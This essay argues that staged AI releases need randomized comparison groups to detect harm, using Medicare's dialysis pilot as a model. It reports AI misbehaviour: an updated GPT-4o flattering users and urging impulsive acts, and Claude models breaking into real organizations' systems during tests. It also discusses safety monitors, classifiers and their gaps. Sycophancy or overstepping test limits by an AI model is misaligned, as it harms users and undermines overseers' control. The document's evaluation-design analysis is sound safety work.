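# Designing Staged Rollouts of AI Systems So That Harms Can Be Detected Against a Counterfactual

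## What a counterfactual is, and how Medicare tests changes region by region

A staged rollout releases a new system to successive groups of people, organizations or places, with a decision between stages on whether to continue. AI developers use staged rollouts to release products, and governments use them to change how public services work. One reason to go in stages is to find harm while it is still small. Fraud, illness and accidents happen at some rate anyway, so watching the first group closely is not enough to show how much harm the system caused. Evaluators also have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or places without the system.

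Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure, has estimated counterfactuals for whole regions for more than a decade. The agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), conducts pilots (it calls them "models") in which some doctors and clinics work under a new payment rule while others continue as before. A pilot on kidney care is a good first example because a simple count of its results gives the wrong answer.

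People whose kidneys have failed need dialysis, a treatment that removes waste and fluid from the body. Most travel to a clinic for it, and a minority do it at home. In January 2021 CMS began a pilot in 95 regions that paid dialysis facilities and kidney doctors extra for home treatment. From July 2022 it also raised or lowered their payments according to their record on home dialysis and transplants. In 2017–2019, before the pilot, 12.0% of Medicare dialysis patients in those regions were on home dialysis in an average month. In 2021–2023 the share was 15.6%, a rise of 3.6 percentage points. The pilot regions had about 60,000 patients in an average month, so this rise amounts to about 2,200 more people on home dialysis. An official with only the two percentages could reasonably conclude that the pilot was a success.

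But home dialysis was growing everywhere. *End-Stage Renal Disease Treatment Choices (ETC) Model*, the third annual evaluation of the pilot (Negrusa, Wiens and colleagues, 2025), traces the upward trend back to 2010. In the 211 regions outside the pilot, the share also rose 3.6 points, from 12.7% to 16.3%.

The same mistake can hide a harm. Suppose fraud complaints fall from 100 to 90 a month in towns without a new AI system, and from 100 to 96 in similar towns that have it. Officials in the towns with the system see complaints going down. But without the system, those towns would probably have had 90 complaints a month, so it has probably added six.

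### Four numbers and one assumption

The regions outside the kidney pilot, which don't have the new payment rule, are its comparison group. Their outcomes are used to estimate the counterfactual. Four numbers are enough for a first estimate.

| Share of patients on home dialysis | 2017–2019 | 2021–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot regions | 12.0% | 15.6% | +3.6 points |
| Comparison regions | 12.7% | 16.3% | +3.6 points |
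| Gap between them | −0.7 points | −0.7 points | 0.0 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group over the same period. This avoids two errors that come from reading only part of the table. Someone who looked only at the top row would credit the pilot with 3.6 points, and someone who looked only at the 2021–2023 column would blame it for a shortfall of 0.7 points, although that gap was there before the pilot started.

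(15.6 − 12.0) − (16.3 − 12.7) = 3.6 − 3.6 = 0.0 points

The pilot regions rose from 12.0% to 15.6%, the same level they would have reached without the pilot if they had grown as the other regions did. When Negrusa and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and time on dialysis, clinic ownership, local poverty and other factors, the estimated effect was −0.07 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.35. So "no effect" here means no effect much bigger than half a point in either direction. The four-year results are similar. Home Dialysis Central's *ESRD Treatment Choices Model After 4 Years* (2026) reports a difference of 0.2% from the control regions.

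Subtracting twice removes the error caused by lasting differences between the groups, such as a region's older population or its long-standing habit of home treatment, and by shocks that affect both groups equally. Any other change that occurs in only one group can still be mistaken for an effect of the pilot. The method therefore relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the pilot, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

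Evaluators can't check that assumption directly, because it concerns a world in which the pilot never happened, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before it began. Negrusa and colleagues ran a placebo test by treating 2019 as if it were the pilot's first year and comparing it with 2017–2018. The pilot could not have affected 2019 results, so a clear "effect" would have meant that the groups' trends were already diverging. For home dialysis, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero (0.07 points, with a standard error of 0.16). A second test, which compared the groups' year-by-year paths before the pilot, also found no clear difference for that outcome.

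Three outcomes failed, all of them measures of patients starting or stopping home dialysis. The evaluators plotted the earlier trends for these three and checked how far they diverged. Three failures are not alarming by themselves, because chance alone would produce four or five with 46 outcomes and a 10% threshold. The outcomes that passed also call for some caution. The placebo estimate for home dialysis has a 90% interval from −0.20 to 0.33, so the test could have missed a slow drift of a few tenths of a point, which is about the size of the effect the evaluators later tried to rule out.

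The assumption is believable here mainly because CMS used random assignment, meaning that a lottery decided which regions got the new rule. CMS used hospital referral regions, 306 areas that divide up the country by where people go for specialized hospital care. It drew 91 of them by lot, with separate draws for the Northeast, Midwest, South and West, and added four that overlap Maryland, where it was already running another pilot. A region's chance of being drawn did not depend on whether its doctors favored home dialysis or whether home dialysis was about to grow there. If CMS had asked for volunteers, regions where doctors already favored home dialysis would have joined, and later growth there would have looked like an effect of the payments.

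With only about 300 regions to draw from, random assignment still leaves some imbalance by chance. Negrusa and colleagues compared the two groups on 175 characteristics, and seven differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. In 2022 CMS also opened a second, voluntary kidney pilot with overlapping goals, which could explain differences in outcomes between the groups. Clinicians who joined it looked after 52% of the patients in the lottery regions and 42% of those elsewhere, counted month by month. Random assignment could not prevent this later difference, which is the kind that breaks parallel trends, so the evaluators had to adjust for it statistically.

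Each region in the lottery is a cluster, a group assigned together. A cluster can also be a metropolitan area or a company. Assigning clusters makes sense when the change applies to an institution, because a dialysis facility, for example, cannot easily operate differently for half its patients. However, it gives less precise results than assigning the same number of patients individually. The kidney pilot covered nearly 142,000 patients in its first three years, but the lottery assigned whole regions, and patients in one region share clinics, doctors and local habits. The evaluators therefore calculated their margins of error at the level of regions. Treating patients as independent would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

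### Who runs the pilots and who judges them

The Affordable Care Act created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, or Innovation Center, within CMS in 2010. It tests new ways of paying for and delivering care, in the hope of spending less without making care worse or improving care without spending more. It gets $10 billion a decade.

Most of the pilots change how much providers are paid and what they are paid for. In some, a hospital receives one price for an operation and the weeks of recovery after it. In others, a group of doctors gets a fixed sum per patient and bears part of the loss if care costs more. A few do something else, such as require approval before Medicare pays for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, or offer coaching to people at risk of diabetes. The Center estimates that building the computer systems, contracts and evaluation plan for one pilot typically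 takes 18 to 36 months, according to *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

Congress also requires the Center to evaluate every pilot and publish the results. CMS staff make sure that a pilot's design allows an evaluation, and an independent contractor then designs the study, analyzes the data and writes the reports. For the kidney pilot, the contractor was the Lewin Group, working with Arbor Research Collaborative for Health and the University of Michigan. *Implementing the End-Stage Renal Disease (ESRD) Treatment Choices (ETC) Model for CMS*, by a different firm, Abt Global, lists the pilot's benchmarks and performance rates among that firm's tasks. So theezvaluation was kept separate from the performance scoring used for payment. Lewin still worked for CMS, the agency whose pilot it was evaluating,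 but unfavorable findings have been published, including the third report's estimate that the pilot had a net cost to Medicare of $99 million over three years.

The data come mostly from billing records. Lewin's team counted a patient as on home dialysis in a given month if home treatment was the dialysis service billed most often that month. The team also used Medicare enrollment files, a national quality-reporting system for dialysis, and the transplant registry. It used surveys and interviews to learn what bills don't record, such as quality of life or why a clinic did not change its practices.

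Participants in a pilot often receive bonuses, and CMS's *Evaluations*, a page on the agency's methods, warns that people commonly mistake these for evidence of savings. CMS calculates a bonus before a payment period or soon after it, by comparing a participant's spending with a target projected from the participant's own past spending. Evaluators estimate savings months later, when the claims are final, using a comparison group.

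Comparing a clinic's spending with a forecast can give a different answer from comparing it with similar clinics, as an invented example shows. A clinic spent $10,000 per patient last year, and CMS forecasts $10,500 for this year. The clinic spends $10,200, which is $300 below the target, and keeps half of the difference, $150, as a bonus. Similar clinics outside the pilot also started at $10,000 but spend only $10,150 this year. The clinic therefore spends $50 more per patient than the comparison group, and with the bonus added, Medicare loses $200 per patient even though the clinic beat its target. An AI developer who checks incident reports against an internal forecast is relying on the same kind of comparison as the payment office. The check may be worth having because it is fast, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

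### The record so far

By January 2025 the Center had tested 70 pilots, of which 24 were still running. CMS had expanded four of them nationwide after they met legal requirements on cost and quality: an early program that let groups of doctors and hospitals share in savings, the diabetes coaching, the ambulance approvals, and quality-linked payments for home health agencies.

The Center's financial results have been worse than expected. In 2010, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, projected that the Center would save money. Applied to 2011–2020, CBO's 2010 method implied that the Center would spend $7.5 billion and reduce spending on care by $10.3 billion. CBO (2023) reviewed the published evaluations and estimated that the Center had spent $7.9 billion running the pilots and saved $2.6 billion on care, a net cost of $5.4 billion after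 rounding. Six of the 49 pilots with published evaluations had produced statistically significant savings.

The other 43 may still have had effects, since a real effect is easy to miss in a small pilot. CBO allowed for this by adding up every pilot's estimate, significant or not, and the total was still a loss. *A Framework for Evaluating the Impact of the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation* (2024), by ASPE, a policy office in the health department that oversees CMS, argues that adding up savings pilot by pilot leaves out the value of the evidence itself and changes that spread through the wider health system. ASPE has an interest in the answer, but its point about wider changes is serious. CBO itself cites studies in which a pilot on hip and knee replacements changed the care of patients the pilot did not cover. CBO's total leaves out any such wider savings or costs.

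Success in a pilot has not always lasted either. The diabetes coaching saved $2,650 per person in its first 15 months of testing, according to GAO, and CMS launched the national version in 2018. By 2021 only 4,848 people on Medicare had taken part, and evaluators found no sign of savings.

Experts forecast that these pilots would save $10.3 billion on care, but estimates based on comparison groups were about a quarter of that. The results are discouraging for payment reform, but they show the value of comparison groups. Without them, many of these pilots would probably have looked successful, as home dialysis would have on a before-and-after count.

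### How far the precedent carries over to AI

The Medicare pilots are a useful model for releasing an AI system in stages. They work at the scale of regions and institutions, where many of the effects of a powerful system would appear. Some use lotteries, and the kidney pilot made participation compulsory for the regions it drew. Outside contractors evaluate the pilots, and the reports are public even when the results are disappointing. But 22 of the 24 pilots running in January 2025 took volunteers. The other two were the kidney pilot and the home health payments, and the home health payments already covered the whole country, so no untreated regions were left. CMS plans to make more of its pilots compulsory.

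Medicare's tests differ most from AI rollouts in speed. A payment rule mostly stays the same. CMS amended the kidney pilot in its second year to give more credit for treating low-income patients, but otherwise tested much the same thing for years. An AI developer may replace its system several times in that period, and an estimate averaged over all the versions may not be accurate for any of them. The developer would have to keep one version fixed throughout each stage, or at least record which group had which version and when. Medicare's reporting is also slow. The kidney pilot's results for the period up to December 2023 came out in August 2025.

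Dialysis clinics bill Medicare to get paid, and they do so in the same way inside and outside the pilot, so evaluators can measure the comparison group as well as the treated group at almost no extra cost. An AI developer, by contrast, has detailed logs on its users but almost no data on people who don't use its system. Medicare's records became less complete after 2021, when a change in the law let all patients with kidney failure move to Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative, whose patients the evaluation leaves out. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of patients the evaluators could follow fell by 34% in the pilot regions and 35% in the others. The comparison remained usable because these losses were nearly equal, but it might not have if the new payments themselves had driven patients away.

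Medicare's participants game the rules. GAO describes how groups of doctors can improve their financial results by dropping practices with sicker patients. But nobody moves to a region testing a dialysis payment in order to use it to harm others. People who want to misuse an AI system will try to get into whichever group has it, and their victims may be anywhere, including in the comparison group.

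The two settings also differ in what happens when a study finds no effect, including when it was too small to detect one. If evaluators cannot show savings, CMS normally does not expand the pilot, and most patients go on as before. But if a developer's study cannot show harm, the natural next step is to release the system to more people.

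## How AI developers stage releases today and what those releases can show

AI developers already release many of their systems in stages for practical reasons, such as keeping a dangerous ability away from criminals, finding out whether customers like a new version, or rationing scarce computing power. None of these goals requires an estimate of what would have happened without the system, so a developer can run a careful staged release and still learn little about how much harm the system does.

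AI developers stage releases in roughly three ways. In a restricted release, the developer gives a system only to partners it has chosen. In a gradual ramp, the developer gives a new version to a growing share of users, often after an A/B test that compares results between two randomly chosen groups, each using a different version. With a delay or internal gate, the developer holds a system back for a set time or until it passes certain tests.

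| | Restricted release | Gradual ramp with A/B test | Delay or internal gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes first | Chosen partners | A small random sample of users | The developer's own staff and testers |
| Possible comparison | Organizations invited later | Users still on the old version | Earlier models on the same tests |
| What the developer records | Software flaws found and fixed, usage logs | Ratings, preferences, usage | Test results |
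| What this can show about harm | How the system behaves with trusted users | Changes in what users do inside the product | Bad behavior under test conditions |

### Restricted release: from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI set the pattern for staged releases in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any passage of text a user gave it. In February OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, citing the danger that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That finding was weak because anyone could download the published versions and run them where OpenAI could not see how they were used.

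Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public because, it said, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that defenders would have a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* puts the number of organizations at nearly 50 at the start, with about 150 more invited later. According to InfoQ (2026), the announcement reminded Reddit users of GPT-2, and some wondered whether the caution was marketing.

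The later invitees are the most natural comparison group for the first 50. While only the first group had the model, an evaluator could have compared how the number of successful break-ins changed in each group. But Anthropic chose the order, and its first partners include some of the world's largest technology companies, which have large security teams and attract capable attackers. Break-ins at these companies could easily have followed a different trend even without the model. The partners also use the model mainly to find and patch flaws, and a patch to widely used software protects organizations still waiting for access, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

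The partners mostly record benefits. They use Mythos Preview to find flaws, write patches and check new software before release, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that such models find. This information is useful but has little bearing on misuse. Glasswing's partners went first because they were unlike the people Anthropic was worried about, whereas the clinics that first got the new payments in the Medicare kidney pilot were much like those that would have got them in a national expansion.

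Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released the same class of model to the public on June 9, 2026, less than three months after the restricted release. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved this switch.

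The safety of Fable 5's public release depended on whether its new classifiers would stop criminals, which two months of use by trusted defenders in the partner stage could not test. Anthropic instead relied on people it had asked to attack the safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find, spent over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on requests of many kinds. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress toward one in a brief first attempt. These results are some evidence of how hard the safeguards are to break, but they don't give an estimate of how many more cyberattacks there would be with Fable 5 than without it.

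Customers who paid by usage could use Fable 5 from the first day. For subscribers, the stages depended on computing capacity. Anthropic planned to include the model in subscription plans until June 22, charge extra for it from June 23, and return it to the plans when capacity allowed. If it had room for only some subscribers after June 22, it could have chosen at random who kept the model, and the rest would have been a randomized comparison group that took little extra work to create. Anthropic later suspended access to both models and then restored it, but because the suspension applied to everyone at once, it allows only a before-and-after comparison.

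### A/B tests and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 some 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, and finished by the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, is unusually frank about how the company missed this before release.

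OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. It ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and general conversation. It ran safety evaluations, which mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, which recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and how they used the product.

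The new version generally did well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of the pre-release tests measured either. OpenAI released the new version based on the fixed tests and the A/B test, despite the expert testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

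The A/B test had a counterfactual, since some users still had the old version, but the outcomes it measured were a problem. People often like being agreed with, and a model that flatters them can get better ratings while doing them harm. OpenAI had made this worse by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which trained the model toward answers that users would rate highly. The A/B test then used ratings to judge the result, so it partly measured whether the training had worked.

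OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy. Besides the new signal, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer test might have helped, but only if it had measured something other than user approval.

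After the release, OpenAI's staff spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

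OpenAI recovered quickly, which shows that monitoring can catch bad behavior when it's visible in the text. But neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how much harm the update did. It's unclear, for example, whether more people than usual quit a job or stopped taking a medicine that weekend. The rollout took about a day, which left almost no time to compare people who had the update with people who didn't. If OpenAI had kept a random 1% of users (about five million people) on the old version, it could have surveyed a sample of them alongside a sample of everyone else.

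Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B experiments, and let behavioral problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to try a model early. Volunteers may well give earlier warnings, but they would make a poor treated group for measuring harm, as volunteer regions would have in the kidney pilot.

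### Delays and internal gates

Sometimes developers decide at the end of a stage not to release a model at all. A developer might, for example, shelve a finished model because it did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

A gate like this compares models with each other. If a new model deceives testers more often than the last one did on the same tasks, the developer finds out before any member of the public is exposed to the model. However, a test score is only a forecast of harm. A developer that stops a release may well prevent some harm, but it also gives up the chance to find out how well its tests predict harm. Stopping is usually still worth it when the tests look bad, but developers then need other evidence to calibrate their gates. Well-measured releases of models that passed could supply some of it.

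In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays earlier in the process, along with a proposal for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic's own first steps include delaying the pretraining of its next model (the long first phase of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose is to improve security and alignment.

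As the other step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly short. He allows for six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself, and six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days.

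The 14-day wait looks very modest as a speed limit, but it could be useful as a rollout stage because Anthropic can observe the whole comparison group, which developers usually can't do. If a randomly chosen half of its research teams started using the new model on day 15 and the other half started some weeks later, Anthropic could measure how much the model speeds up research. If every team starts on the same day, it can only compare research before and after that date.

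Better evidence on that question would be useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, tried to answer it from outside in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Even those who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A lottery among teams would rule out some of those interpretations, though it would not make the evidence public.

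### Is monitoring enough?

Developers can make a good case for doing without comparison groups. They can monitor everyone who uses a system, while a trial covers only a sample, and they can act within days. OpenAI spotted and reversed the GPT-4o update within a week, whereas the kidney pilot's latest results took 20 months to appear. OpenAI also argues that no set of tests will catch every problem in advance, and that real-world use helps it notice subtle ones. For its most capable models, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks that a user spreads over many requests. It accepts that it probably can't prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

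Some harms can be traced to an AI system without a comparison group. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. The logs record what the models did, so no control group is needed to establish that these break-ins would not have happened without Claude. People in a comparison group also miss out on any benefits of the system.

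But the same incidents also show how monitoring can fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. That set included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

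A serious event went unnoticed for about seven months even though the company's own logs recorded it in full. The transcripts came from tests, not customers, and the wider search was reassuring about what else the logs contained. But the event was discovered only because an outside evaluator asked for data, and developers can't count on that happening.

Safeguards can have gaps too. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover conversations with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of these conversations at 133 million. Anthropic could not have learned about the requests in them by counting blocked requests, because they never reached a filter.

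Outsiders have been able to confirm little about how well the monitoring works. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for that rating at length, with an appendix on how the company monitors the use of its models internally. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought that "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public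 version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers could therefore judge Anthropic's argument, but they could not test the monitoring, for example by planting bad behavior and seeing whether the system caught it. The monitoring also mostly covers Anthropic's internal use, so the review gives less evidence about how well the company would notice harm among its customers. Outsiders may be able to confirm more in future, because Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access like that of employees.

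Even with perfect monitoring, developers would have trouble detecting when an update adds to harms that are already common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people use a chatbot each week and that one in 10,000 of them, or 50,000 people, would have a mental-health crisis that week anyway. An update that raises the rate by 2% would add 1,000 crises a week. The developer's logs might contain thousands of distressing conversations, many with bad replies from the chatbot, but the developer couldn't tell from them which 1,000 people would otherwise have been all right. The weekly total also varies with holidays, exams and the news, so an increase of 1,000 could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. Those events would also affect a random group of users kept on the old version, so comparing crisis rates between the two groups would help separate the update's effect from that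 variation.

User reports also miss the many victims who are not users. Someone who loses money to a scammer may not know that an AI system wrote the messages, and cannot flag them with a thumbs-down button. Monitoring works best for rare, distinctive events that leave a trace in the logs, like the four break-ins. It is much worse at detecting an increase in something that was already happening, or harm that appears outside the logs.

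### Randomized comparisons so far

None of the releases described here had both a randomized comparison group and outcomes measured outside the product. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had a randomized comparison group but recorded only ratings, preferences and usage. Project Glasswing's partners can count the flaws they fix in their own software, which is an outcome outside the product, but Anthropic chose the partners instead of selecting them at random. These are only a handful of releases by two companies, so some developer may have published a rollout with both.

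Developers have come closer in trials that were separate from any release. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to one that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. They then asked about loneliness and time spent with other people, which usage logs can't measure. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare ways of using a chatbot but not measure the effect of having one. Google has also published a randomized trial of an AI tutor, with pupils' math scores as the outcome. Developers can evidently assign people at random and measure real-world outcomes, at least for a product that is already public and for harms or benefits that the researchers thought to measure.

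## Choosing which harms to look for

OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update missed the harm because nobody had arranged to measure it. Designers therefore have to decide what to measure before they decide who gets the system first. A late decision is hard to fix because difference-in-differences requires data on each outcome from both before and after the rollout, and a missed baseline survey of how people felt can't be run later.

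### What Medicare measures

Every evaluation of a Medicare pilot covers total spending and hospital use. Evaluators add other measures to suit the pilot, such as emergency visits or patients' own reports of their health. Most quality measures have come from billing records, according to GAO. Bills list the services a patient received, which is enough to tell whether a pilot reduced avoidable hospital stays. But bills contain little about what the care was like. A patient who switched to home dialysis and found it exhausting would look the same in the bills as one who was glad they had switched.

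The CMS Innovation Center's priorities influenced what it learned. In its first decade it designed pilots mainly to cut spending. CMS has never expanded a pilot mainly because it improved care, although the law allows this. It now sets quality goals earlier and makes more use of patients' reports. Collecting fuller data takes money and people's time, and CMS acknowledges that evaluators often have to compromise. Its evaluations also end when the pilot does, so they miss any later effects on patients' health.

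An AI developer's usage logs have similar strengths and weaknesses to Medicare's bills. They are detailed and cheap to collect, but they cover what people did with the system, not what happened to them afterwards. A developer who mainly wants to know whether customers like a new version will also tend to collect data about that. To find harm, someone has to name the harms in advance and arrange to record them in both groups.

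### Sorting the candidates

The designer can start with a long list of possible harms, taken from past incidents, test results and expert testers' concerns, and then ask four questions about each.

1. Would a single case be a catastrophe? If so, the evidence has to come from somewhere other than counting cases during a rollout.
2. Could an investigator trace a case to the system, for example through its logs? If so, the developer needs good reporting and can do without a comparison group.
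3. If not, how often does the harm happen without the system? The developer needs a comparison group, and the rarer the harm, the larger both groups have to be.
4. Could the harm take longer to appear than the stage will last? If so, some people have to go without the system for longer.

Fraud losses, self-harm, job loss and lower grades are all common and have many causes besides AI, so the developer needs a comparison group and records that cover people who don't use its product.

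| Harm | Other causes | Records covering people with and without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses | Data leaks, new kinds of scam | Bank reimbursements, police reports |
| Self-harm | Illness, bereavement, time of year | Hospital admissions |
| Job loss | Interest rates, trade, failing companies | Payroll and unemployment-insurance data |
| Lower grades | Absence, teaching, a harder exam | Exams that pupils sit without AI |

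These records are only useful if people collect them the same way in both groups. If towns with a new AI system also get a publicity campaign about AI scams, more victims there may go to the police, and fraud will seem to have risen when only reporting has. Bank reimbursements would be a useful check on the police reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends similar checks for public counts of AI incidents, against records such as insurance settlements and audits. It also calls for better data on exposure (how many people used a system and how much). Without those data, a rise in incidents may only reflect a rise in use.

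For rare harms that leave a trace, the effort should go into reporting and investigation. The law already requires some of this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main rules. Under the EU's AI Act, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But these deadlines don't help if nobody notices the incident. The paper also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It adds that developers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects and would depend on reports from the people affected.

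Slow harms include dependence on a chatbot, withdrawal from other people and the loss of skills that an AI system makes unnecessary. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that only continuous monitoring after release can detect such harms as they build up. It recommends separate baselines for different age groups, because longer sessions might be healthy for adults but a sign of dependence in teenagers. This is sensible, but even years of data on users don't show how their skills or friendships would have changed without the system. For that, the developer needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without the system after most others have it. The developer has to choose this group before general release, while many people have still never used the system. After two years, it could ask both groups to write or program without AI and compare the results.

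People in a holdout that lasts for years miss the benefits, and many will probably turn to a rival product. A long holdout is therefore better suited to measuring the effect of one product or feature than the effect of AI as a whole.

Some harms, such as a first psychotic episode in someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day, are rare and can also have other causes. No investigator can say for certain what caused a particular case, and there may be too few cases to reveal a difference between groups unless the groups are enormous. The malaria vaccine pilot described below dealt with a similar problem.

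### What no cases can prove

Suppose a developer releases a system to a million people, looks for a rare, traceable harm, and finds none. The risk may still be above zero, but the developer can calculate an upper limit on it. Let *p* be the probability that any one user suffers the harm, and assume that cases are independent. The probability that none of *n* users suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability equals 5%.

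(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a million users and no cases, the 95% upper bound is three cases per million users. If the developer then releases the system to a billion people, the result from the first stage is compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 cases.

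If no cases of a harm appear in one stage, the upper bound on expected cases in the next is three times the factor by which the number of users grows. A developer who then goes from one million users to ten million can expect at most about 30 cases at that confidence level, and will learn more before expanding further. Going straight from one million to a billion raises the bound to about 3,000.

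The calculation assumes that the developer would have noticed every case. If it would have noticed only one in ten, the bound rises to 30 per million, or 30,000 cases among a billion users. If the first stage lasted a month and the risk is the same every month, a billion people using the system for a year could suffer 36,000 cases, even if the developer would have noticed every case in the first stage. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking, when a study reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied for how long.

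Drug companies use the rule for side effects that turn up only after a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance is to estimate the frequency from the number of patients in the trials, where nobody had the side effect, rather than from the rate at which doctors and patients report it. Nobody knows what share of cases gets reported, so a frequency based on reports could be far too low. The trial-based method can make a side effect look more common than it is, but that is reasonable given the alternative. AI developers who divide user complaints by the number of users have the same problem with unreported cases.

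### Misuse and catastrophe

The rule of three also assumes that early users resemble later ones. People who plan a fraud or an attack can choose when to act, and they may avoid an early stage because they expect the developer to watch new users closely, or because they want others to find the gaps in the safeguards first. If the developer admits only trusted partners, they may not be able to join at all. A partner stage without misuse therefore gives almost no bound on misuse after general release, however many people took part.

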